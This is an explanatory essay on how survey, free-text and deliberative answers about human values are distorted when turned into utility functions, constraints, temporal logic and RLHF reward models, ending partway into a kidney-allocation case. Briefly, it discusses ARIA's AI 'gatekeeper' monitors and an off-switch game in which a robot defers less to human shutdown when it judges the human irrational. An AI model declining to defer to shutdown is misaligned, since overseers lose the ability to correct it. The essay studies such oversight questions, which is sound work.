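# What is lost in translating elicited human values into formal specifications

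## What elicitation produces and what formal methods accept

Value elicitation is any procedure that asks people what they value and records the answers, such as a survey, an interview or a citizens' panel. A formal specification states what a system should do in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can search for the behaviour that scores best under it or prove that a system never breaks it. Anyone who wants a machine to act on people's values needs both, but people answer in choices, sentences and conditional agreements, while optimisers and proof checkers accept functions, constraints, formulas and rules. Translating the answers into these forms changes what people said.

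### Three kinds of answer, four kinds of target

A hypothetical town council has to decide how delivery drones may fly over the town. It starts with a survey, in which most residents rank quiet first, speed second and cost last. Rankings and comparisons are ordinal data, which record which option is better, while cardinal data would also record by how much. In the survey's comment box, one resident writes "not near the school when children are out, unless it is medicine". This is free text, a person's own words in no fixed format. The council then convenes a panel of residents, who hear from the drone operator, argue for two weekends and accept night flights "if neighbours are properly consulted". A deliberating group's verdict is a conclusion its members reach together after discussion, and it often carries conditions.

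The council's engineers can write their specification in four kinds of language:

- A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes, and training pushes the agent towards the highest total. Instance: a delivery loses one point for every minute it takes.
- A constraint is a condition that an acceptable solution must meet, whatever else it achieves. Instance: at most 50 decibels at the nearest house.
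- A temporal-logic formula is a statement about a sequence of events, built with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Instance: always, if the battery runs low, the drone eventually lands.
- A rule with exceptions is a general rule together with its defeaters, the "unless" clauses that suspend or replace it in stated circumstances. Instance: drones stay out of the park, unless someone there needs a defibrillator.

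The engineers can force any of the three answers into any of the four languages. Below is one attempt at each of the twelve pairs, for which the engineers supplied every number.

| | Utility or reward function | Constraint | Temporal-logic formula | Rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: quiet, then speed, then cost | Deduct 3 points per decibel, 2 per minute, 1 per pound | At most 50 decibels at the nearest house | Always: noise is at or below 50 decibels | Take the quietest route, unless it adds more than 10 minutes |
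| Resident: not near the school when children are out, unless it is medicine | Deduct 100 points per minute within 200 metres of the school from 8:30 to 15:30, and nothing if the cargo is medicine | In those hours, only medical cargo within 200 metres | Always: if the drone is within 200 metres in those hours, the cargo is medicine | Keep 200 metres away in those hours, unless the cargo is on the pharmacy's list |
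| Panel: night flights if neighbours are properly consulted | Deduct 500 points for a night flight over a street with no consultation on record | Night routes only over streets with a consultation on record | No night flight over a street until its consultation has closed | No night flights, unless the operator wrote to every household 14 days before |

The resident's sentence is easiest to translate into a rule with exceptions, because her "unless" is already a defeater. The utility function turns her "not" into a penalty. It deducts 100 points for one minute beside the school, the same as for 50 minutes of delivery time, so a drone that faces an hour's detour will fly past the children. The ranking fits best in the utility function. The panel's verdict doesn't fit any of the formal methods, because its condition concerns how an operator treats people, which no instrument on a drone measures.

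### Discarded, added and inexpressible content

Discarded content is anything people expressed that the specification leaves out. The 50-decibel constraint keeps the wish for quiet but drops the rest of the ranking. A flight at 30 decibels is treated as no better than one at 50, and the preference for speed over cost is lost. The rule about letters to households leaves out the word "properly", which may have been the whole point for the panel.

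Added content is anything in the specification that people never expressed and the translator had to choose. The resident never mentioned 200 metres or 8:30. She also didn't say whether a box of plasters counts as medicine, so the pharmacy's list now determines that. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, describes the same thing across a whole field: guidelines for AI too often state values in non-specific language, developers have to interpret them, and the results may be inconsistent across contexts.

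The weights in the utility function are probably the most consequential addition in the table. Suppose the drone can follow the river, at 50 decibels, 14 minutes and £4, or the high street, at 54 decibels, 7 minutes and £3. If each decibel loses 3 points, each minute 2 and each pound 1, the river route loses 150 + 28 + 4 = 182 points and the high street 162 + 14 + 3 = 179, so the drone takes the high street. If each decibel loses 4 points instead, the totals are 232 and 233, and the drone follows the river. Both sets of weights rank quiet above speed and speed above cost, and the survey gives no reason to choose one set over the other. Strictly, the survey doesn't even justify giving noise the largest weight and cost the smallest, because the size of a weight depends on the unit. If the engineers count time in seconds, the same concern for speed has a weight of one thirtieth, far below the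 weight on cost.

Inexpressible content is anything people expressed that cannot be stated in the target language. A formula in ordinary temporal logic is either true or false of a flight log. It can rule out flights above 50 decibels, but it cannot rank the quieter of two permitted flights as better, so everything the survey recorded about "better" must be reduced to a threshold. This differs from discarded content, such as speed and cost, which the engineers could have kept by writing a utility function instead. Each of the four languages has gaps of this kind, though the gaps differ.

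Formal methods restrict vocabulary as well as grammar. A computer can evaluate the formula for night flights only if somebody ties the word "consultation" to an event in a database, such as the date on a letter. An event or quantity that stands for a value in this way is called a proxy. By using the letter as a proxy, the engineers have dropped the question of whether anyone listened to the neighbours and added a 14-day period that no panel member proposed. Some AI developers avoid this step by leaving the specification in ordinary language, so the model has to interpret it.

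Measurement error is a separate problem from translation loss. If only retired people answered the survey, or tired respondents ticked quiet because the form listed it first, the record would differ from what residents value. A larger sample or a better questionnaire could fix that, but translation losses would remain. If all 9,000 residents had answered with care, the council would know for certain that they rank quiet above speed, but still not how many minutes a decibel is worth to them. Questions the council never asked, such as one about birds, are also an elicitation problem, because residents expressed no view for a translator to discard. In practice, elicitation and translation are harder to separate, because whoever designs a survey may already have the target language in mind and ask only about what it can express.

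### A proof is relative to its specification

An optimum is the best option according to some function, and a proof shows that a system meets some specification. If the function or specification misstates what the town wants, neither the optimum nor the proof corrects the mistake. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article on AI-written code, separates specification, which describes what a program should do, from verification, which checks that the program does it. Even the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" has two formal readings, and a program could be proved correct under either. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program following one reading returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A program following the other removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4.

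Experts overlook such faults too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the program to return all the common elements. The drone town's specification has the same fault. A drone that never takes off meets every constraint and every formula in the table, because nobody thought to write down that the town wants its parcels delivered. An automated check caught the fault in the list specification by comparing it with examples of correct and altered outputs. But someone has to vouch for the examples, and Lahiri treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

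This was mostly a worry for specialists while proofs were rare, but that is changing quickly. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that had historically required years of expert effort. Anthropic's model Claude produced the proofs and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs.

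According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where an automated tester feeds data into a library. The proofs address a narrow property, whether the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and hold within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A library can have this property and still compute wrong answers. Anthropic didn't need to survey anyone about the property, because hardly anyone wants a crash. A specification for drones flying over a town would require asking people what they want.

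Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the new bottleneck is specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They write on a verification firm's blog, so they have an interest in the point, but it is hard to fault. When a proof took years, few people would have paid for one about delivery drones. Once proofs are cheap, engineers can prove that a drone never comes within 200 metres of the school, but the children still depend on 200 metres being the right reading of "near".

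### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, set out to build "gatekeepers" through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. These are AI systems that monitor other AI systems and keep their behaviour safe. A gatekeeper would contain a formal model of a domain, such as energy or transport, and safety specifications for it. The plan left open who decides what counts as safe.

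On 15 October 2024, ARIA invited proposals on what it called sociotechnical integration. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted tools to help representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and bargaining methods for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled. It suggested aggregating "reach-avoid" specifications (get to this place, never enter that one) into a single function that scores whole trajectories. In the drone town, that would mean combining every resident's required and forbidden zones into one score for each flight path. ARIA also suggested eliciting societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents occur against how many people they kill, and which the nuclear and aviation industries already use to manage risk. It expected the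 teams to produce mathematical theories, algorithms, decision procedures that an organisation could write into its bylaws, and philosophical or strategic insights.

The agency funded six teams, which it names on a programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*:

- Markus Brill (University of Warwick): aggregating safety preferences for AI systems by the methods of social choice, the theory of collective decisions
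- Aviv Ovadya (AI & Democracy Foundation): deliberative AI specifications and infrastructure
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe (Meaning Alignment Institute): field building for better formal models of society
- Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI): law-following AI
- Alex Petropoulos (Centre for Future Generations): AI-enabled governance models for organisations that develop advanced AI
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe (University of Birmingham) with Yang Zhang (CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security): privacy-preserving verification of AI safety

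Going by the titles, only Brill's and Ovadya's projects sit squarely on the road from people's answers to a specification.

A year later the programme changed course. Its director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. A team that trained specialised AI for the programme now seemed much less valuable, so ARIA cancelled the competition for such a team and broadened the toolkit for mathematical assurance. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor Nora Ammann moves the £18 million once earmarked for machine learning into the toolkit. She also drops the aim of an early international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, in favour of societal resilience.

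Ammann still raises the questions from the 2024 call. She wants processes in which diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and bargaining solutions that work when information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain. Her reason is that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

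She defines a specification as consisting of probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the town, one such claim might be that drones raise the chance of an injury over a year by at most one in a million. The residents' input is far from this form, since no resident has expressed a probability in the survey, the comment box or the panel.

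ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists sociotechnical integration as part of the programme, but the open funding round is for cybersecurity. There are good technical reasons for that choice. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. Choosing cybersecurity also postpones the hard part of translating values into specifications, since few members of the public have competing views on what a firewall should let through. Ammann's longer list of possible applications includes energy dispatch and healthcare triage, where a specification would have to determine whose power is cut first and which patients wait.

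## From choices between options to a utility function

The drone engineers had to invent their weights because the survey recorded only a ranking. People can supply some of the missing numbers if researchers ask them about gambles, count how often they pick each option, or ask how much money an improvement is worth to them. Each method needs its own assumptions, and all of them assume that a person can compare any two options.

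### What rankings and lotteries fix

Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C. Any function that gives A the highest number and C the lowest represents this ranking, so utilities of 10, 9 and 0 work as well as 10, 1 and 0. A ranking fixes a utility function only up to an increasing transformation, which means the numbers can change as long as their order stays the same.

This freedom is harmless when outcomes are certain, because an optimiser using either function picks A when it's available and B when it isn't. But suppose the choice is between B for certain and a coin toss that gives A on heads and C on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 5 under both functions. If the utilities of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the optimiser takes B. If they are 10, 1 and 0, it takes the toss. Both functions fit everything the person said, but they lead to opposite actions. Almost every real action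 has uncertain results, so an optimiser runs into such cases all the time.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that choices between lotteries remove most of this freedom. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem needs four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R.
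- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value matches the person's ranking of lotteries exactly. That function is unique up to scale and origin, so the only changes allowed are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

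In principle, a researcher can measure the value of B by assigning 10 to A and 0 to C, then varying the chance of A in a gamble between A and C until the person finds the gamble exactly as good as B. If that happens at a 90% chance of A, B is worth 9; at 10%, it is worth 1. The person has only made comparisons, so comparisons can produce cardinal data if they are between lotteries.

A utility measured this way mixes how much someone values B with how much they dislike risk. Its zero and unit are also arbitrary for each person, so the theorem doesn't justify adding one resident's 9 to another's 4, which matters when a specification has to serve a whole town. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that economists were already arguing in 1953 about whether utilities can be compared between people.

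### Choice frequency as a measure of strength

Developers of language models rarely ask about lotteries. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model, which can score any response, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. To get from picks to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model:

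P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Solving for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that go to A. If annotators split evenly, the difference is 0. It is about 1 when 73% choose A, 2.9 at 95%, and 4.6 at 99%. Annotators never state how much better A is, so the size of the difference is inferred from how often they pick it.

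The inference is sound if people perceive the value of each option with a random error, and if the errors are equally large for every pair. People then often mix up options that are close in value and seldom mix up options that are far apart, so the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. But the errors may not be equally large for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to a response. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Annotators pick the better response nearly every time in both cases. If they do so 99% of the time, both improvements get a score of 4.6, and training treats them as equally important.

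People reliably choose the correctly spelled version because a spelling mistake is easy to see, even though it hardly matters. How often people choose an option therefore reflects how visible the difference is and, when choices are pooled across many people, how widely they share a taste. It reflects importance only when importance coincides with these factors. If exactly 100% of choices favor one option, the formula gives no finite score, so the score depends on the method the developer uses to keep the fit finite.

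The problem is worse in real datasets because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. A single comparison doesn't show how often annotators would choose one response over the other, so the reward model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs. The inferred strength of a preference therefore depends on which pairs the model treats as similar, something no annotator judged.

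### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum prove that the problem goes beyond the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second. Their comparison data would be identical, so any training algorithm would pick the same model for both developers and be wrong for one of them. No algorithm given only such comparisons, however many, can always find the best model.

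This kind of trade-off occurs in training. In one run with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that builds the Bradley–Terry formula into the training objective, the fit improved on average but ended up worse than at the start on 27 of 100 validation examples. Which examples got worse was not determined by information about what people cared about.

The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it is a little narrower than the paper's slogan that alignment needs cardinal feedback. An annotator's answer to "would you rather have the medical fix or the spelling fix?" would settle the trade-off and still be ordinal data. The lottery method works for the same reason. But the number of questions comparing responses across prompts grows quickly, and an annotator can use a number to answer many of them at once.

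Whitfill and Slocum used money as the measure. For over 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. When one response to a request for common data structures was complete and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", the labelled improvement was 6.34, compared with 0.13 for two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family". The labellers informally reported that giving a price took them roughly 6–10% longer than just picking the better response.

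A model trained on these prices predicted held-out prices with 55.92% lower mean squared error than a model trained only on the choices. This shows that the prices contain a signal that Bradley–Terry scores don't recover. Because both models were tested on predicting willingness to pay, the result doesn't yet show that the prices measure what people value.

In a smaller experiment, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% and 33.33%. In full-scale training, the model gave the preferred response about as often with price data (51.6%) as with choice data (51.1%). Weighting the results by price widened the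 gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, but the price-trained model did worse on purely stylistic differences. Training on prices had shifted the model's gains from style to substance, which had higher prices.

This method relies on assumptions about money. The labellers never paid the amounts they stated, and people can be freer with hypothetical money than with their own. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement priced at $5 is worth five improvements priced at $1. To put everyone on one scale, it divides each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. That does little harm in the paper, where the preference to be satisfied is the developer's. In the drone town it would add substantial content, because the engineers would be giving a resident who barely notices drones the same spread of prices as one who lives under the flight path.

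Other researchers try to estimate the strength of preferences with less effort. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", and learns from the data where the boundaries between grades fall on the reward scale. Its models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to answer, on the idea that a quick choice reflects a clear preference. It recovers differences in utility better than Bradley–Terry alone, but the advantage shrinks as the timing data get noisier. People can also answer quickly because the question is easy, as when one option contains a spelling mistake.

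### Averaging over people who disagree

When preferences come from many people rather than one person or one developer, counting their choices ignores how strongly each person feels. Suppose 60% of a population gain 1 unit of utility from having A rather than B, the other 40% gain 10 from having B rather than A, and these gains are comparable between people. If everyone chooses without error, A wins by 60 to 40, but B has the higher average utility, with 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

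It helps if people make mistakes, because inconsistent choices reveal weak preferences. Suppose people choose with Bradley–Terry noise. The 60% who gain only 1 from A pick it 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 from B almost always pick B. A's share is then 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44%, so B wins.

This only partly solves the problem. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices puts B ahead by about 0.25, when the true average gap is 3.4. If the majority gains 3 from A instead of 1, it picks A 95% of the time. A's overall share then rises to 57% and A wins, although B still has the higher average utility, 4.0 to 1.8. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.29 would produce the same 57%, so nobody can tell from the percentage alone which option is better on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this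 ambiguity arises whenever the relationship between preference strength and choice probability isn't a straight line.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) attributes the fault to the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. In a simplified setting, pooled fitting recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight depends on how steep the curve is at the strength of their preferences. The curve is steepest at indifference and flattens as preferences get stronger, so people with stronger preferences get less weight. The slope is about 0.2 at a utility difference of 1 and about 0.00005 at a difference of 10.

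Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by what social-choice theorists call distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. They scale utilities to between 0 and 1 and use a parameter β for how reliably people choose, with a higher β meaning less noise. The example with gains of 1 and 10 then becomes gains of 0.1 and 1 with β = 10. A method that picked A there would deliver an average utility of 0.06 when 0.4 was possible, a ratio of 6.7.

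They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It treats the comparison data as a game between two models and looks for a model whose responses no other model's responses beat on average. In practice, training also limits how far a model may move from its starting point, and this limit matters a lot. The table gives the bounds for large β and unlimited data, including a tighter one from 2026.

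| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF, by Gölz and colleagues | between about β and the order of β² | at least exponential in β, or unbounded, depending on how pairs are sampled |
| RLHF, by Alipour and Goyal | at most about β | not covered |

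With β = 10, Nash learning thus guarantees about a fifth of the best possible average utility, which is the most any method can guarantee if each person answers one question. But Nash learning also picks A in the example where the majority gains 3, because with only two options it follows the majority.

If training can change the model without limit, only the top score matters, and RLHF only has to get the winner roughly right. The sizes of the scores also matter when changes are limited, because training has to choose which ones to make. Pooled fitting distorts those sizes, which is probably why RLHF does so much worse under a limit.

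Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reach a more favorable conclusion about training on comparisons. They lower the upper bound for RLHF without the limit on movement from the order of β² to about β, which is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee. They take this as theoretical support for methods that aggregate pairwise choices, since the same voting rule has no finite bound in the classical theory, where people vote without error. However, their result does not cover RLHF with the limit on movement, which developers do impose, and the exponential bound applies in that case.

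The voting rule is the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn competitor. Fitting the scores therefore amounts to holding a Borda election, though few developers intend that, and the outcome depends on which responses are in the pool. Say 60% of people prefer A to B, 50% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. With one response of each kind, A beats a random competitor 55% of the time and B 65%, so B ranks first. Add eight near-copies of B to the pool and A rises to 59% while each B falls to 53%, so A ranks first even though no one's opinion has changed. Language models produce many near-copies, which makes the composition of the pool another piece of added content.

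Nash learning also adds to the preferences people express. Its implementers must decide how to treat pairs that no one has compared, and the implementation in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) enters them as an even split.

A fitted reward model can contradict even a unanimous preference. It scores all responses with one set of parameters, so it can't set each response's score independently. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters, and construct cases where every voter prefers one response but the fitted reward model scores the other higher. The disputed comparisons influence the parameters so strongly that a small difference on which all voters agree gets the wrong sign. Earlier work had shown this for linear reward models, and Hollender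 and Kraiczy extend it to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks of fixed width. They can rule it out for linear rewards if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and are equally long, an idealised condition that data collectors could try to approach.

All these results use average utility as their standard, which is itself a choice. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many would favour the first response because it serves everyone equally well. One comparison per person can't support that judgment either, because an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing camps would both answer 50–50. A second comparison per person, which is a small addition to a survey, is enough to tell them apart under fairly mild conditions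 on the structure of preferences.

### When neither option is better

Completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two options, can fail in hard choices like the one Sartre's student faced. He had to decide between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother, and he found neither option better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the case to explain the small-improvement test. If the two options were equally good, any slight improvement to one of them would settle the matter. But the student would still be stuck if he could do a little more for the war effort than he had thought, so the options aren't equally good. They are incommensurable, and his preferences are incomplete.

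A forced choice does not record why someone chose an option. When someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, Wang notes, they may prefer Lisbon, have picked arbitrarily between incommensurable cities, or have deliberated until a preference formed. They may also not know enough about either city. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses two versions of the trolley problem to distinguish conflict from indifference. People asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers may feel powerful reasons on both sides, whereas they have no reason to choose either way between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. If they answer both questions at random, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two options in each pair equal scores. An optimiser will then let any tiny bonus decide, which is acceptable for the sandwich and the bag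 but not for the mother and the strangers.

A person who has to choose repeatedly between incomparable options may choose differently each time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such a person looks irrational to a machine that assumes complete preferences. The paper uses a game in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human who can switch it off. The robot has less reason to defer if it takes the human to be irrational, so in this model a questionnaire without a "can't say" box could weaken the case for human oversight.

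*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving annotators an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and not penalising them for using it. Wang doubts that this would capture incommensurability, because most respondents can't reliably tell it from uncertainty or indifference without some training in the concepts. That is a fair objection to reading the answer as a report of incommensurability, but a weaker objection to offering the option. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that reports of indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences, even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. Forcing people to choose caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others.

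Pairwise questions can also miss what people value, even when people answer them easily. A drone-town resident may want noise shared fairly among the streets. Whether the next flight should follow the river or the high street then depends on where the other flights went, but a question about one delivery doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities, no matter how many cases people judge. Studies of who should receive a kidney often use the same style of question, although fairness across patients is important there.

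Tan and colleagues argue that a utility function treats all values as commensurable, because it assigns every option a number on one scale. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, which would make any utility function an approximation at best. Preferences alone also leave out people's reasons, which makes it hard to predict what someone would want in a new situation. Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these norms.

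Wang objects that norms have the same problem. A role can require both efficiency and fairness without specifying how to trade one off against the other, so hard choices arise within the norms too. He adds that the alternatives to preference data rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic. The objection about hard choices seems right, but it shows only that norms would not eliminate them. Norms would still preserve information about which considerations were in conflict, which comparisons discard.

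Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the broadest case, arguing against any fixed formal statement of values, whether a reward function or a written constitution. He argues first that data about what people choose can't establish what ought to happen. Second, he argues that if Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, no consistent utility function can represent them completely. His third argument is that powerful systems change the world a specification refers to, so its words, such as "consent", come to cover cases its authors never imagined.

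Spizzirri argues only that static specification is insufficient for alignment that stays robust as systems become more capable and autonomous. He accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded, supervised tools, and he concedes that he hasn't excluded every workaround. His alternative is a system whose values keep developing through interaction, though he calls it an open question whether anyone can build one. The argument from changing circumstances favours specifications that people can revise, but the argument from incommensurable values gives revision much less support, because a revisable specification still has to settle the conflicts that arise before its next revision.

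### Several utility functions, one action

Formal languages can express incomplete preferences. Robert Aumann developed expected-utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions, rather than a single one, can represent such preferences. The person prefers one lottery to another exactly when it is at least as good according to every function in the set and better according to at least one. If some functions rank the first lottery higher and others rank the second higher, the two are incomparable.

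In the drone example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for decibels, minutes and pounds, the river route lost 182 points and the high street 179. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the totals were 232 and 233. If the engineers keep both functions because the survey supports both, neither route is better than the other. If the river route were 50 pence cheaper, its totals would fall to 181.5 and 231.5. It would still lose more points than the high street under the first function and fewer under the second, so the pair passes the small-improvement test for incommensurability. If the river route were two minutes faster instead, its totals would be 178 and 228, and it would be better under both functions.

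Wang sketches the same design for AI agents. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and would count a choice as settled only if all of them agreed. He presents this as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is feasible. A set of functions adds less to what the residents said than a single function does, since nobody has to pretend that a weight of 3 is right and 4 is wrong. But somebody still has to decide which weights belong in the set, and even if 3 and 4 are acceptable, the residents haven't said whether 5 is.

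Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) reaches a similar position from population ethics. Several plausible principles in that field together imply a cycle, in which each outcome in a series must be at least as good as the one before, yet the first must be better than the last. Eckersley proposes either an order that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked or a probability for each complete order, such as 70% that A is better and 30% that B is. He also proves that escaping a cycle requires leaving at least two pairs unranked, because transitivity would settle a single unranked pair from the remaining comparisons.

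None of this tells an agent what to do when it reaches a gap, and even doing nothing is an action, often a bad one. Spizzirri argues that methods that keep several objectives separate face the same problem, because the system must eventually select one policy by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a human. Eckersley also lists searching for a clearly better option and doing research to break the tie, but he considers none of the possibilities ideal.

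An arbitrary choice between incomparable options can even do harm when an agent makes several choices in a row. An agent that holds an improved version of A may swap it for B, which is incomparable to both versions of A, and later swap B for plain A. It ends up with something clearly worse than it started with, although neither swap looked wrong. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse, but engineers have to add that memory and rule.

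The arbitrariness matters more when the stakes are higher. Wang finds it entirely appropriate to pick between Lisbon and Barcelona at random, but unfitting for Sartre's student to toss a coin. He also notes that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice back to its driver, because there may be too many of them and too little time. A drone can alternate between the river and the high street without wronging anyone much. But if it has to choose between letting residents sleep and delivering a medicine that might be urgent, the engineers need to decide beforehand whether it should pick or call someone. They can't use the residents' ranking of quiet, speed and cost to make that decision.

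## Organ allocation, from survey answers to an optimised policy

Who should receive a donated organ is one of the few moral questions for which researchers have both surveyed people and used their answers in an optimiser. Transplant systems already use matching algorithms, so there was already a program that could use weights derived from the answers.

Many people who need a kidney know someone who would donate one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange pools such pairs of patients and donors. Two pairs can swap if each donor is a match for the other pair's patient, and cycles of three or more pairs work the same way. An algorithm chooses a set of cycles in which no pair appears twice, and in most exchanges a committee gives some patients extra weight. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, derived such weights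 from surveys they ran in 2016 and 2017. They offer the method as a proof of concept and don't advocate using their weights on real patients.

### From free text to eight patients

The researchers first recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped attributes that the American allocation algorithm already uses, such as medical compatibility. The team considered only categories that more people wanted to include than to exclude. Age led with 80 mentions for and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). Dependents came next with only 18 to 5, ahead of criminal record, expected future, contribution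 to society and attitude. Because of the sharp drop after general health, the researchers kept the top three categories.

This step discards dependents and criminal record as factors, along with any reasons or objections people gave. Ten people said that age should play no part, which is a request for a constraint, but the count treated their answers as ten votes that were outvoted. The counts also measure what came to mind more than what people would endorse. Freedman and colleagues note that 30 people might have said yes to criminal record if asked directly, and their instructions had mentioned age as an example.

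Each category then became a choice between two descriptions. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The researchers wrote all six descriptions, adding content that was not in the survey answers. Someone who had complained about unhealthy habits, for example, may have been thinking of smoking rather than drinking. A new group of people judged the descriptions, so those who had named the attributes had no chance to object to the proxies. Two values per attribute also cannot represent the view that ages 30 and 40 are much the same but 60 and 70 are not.

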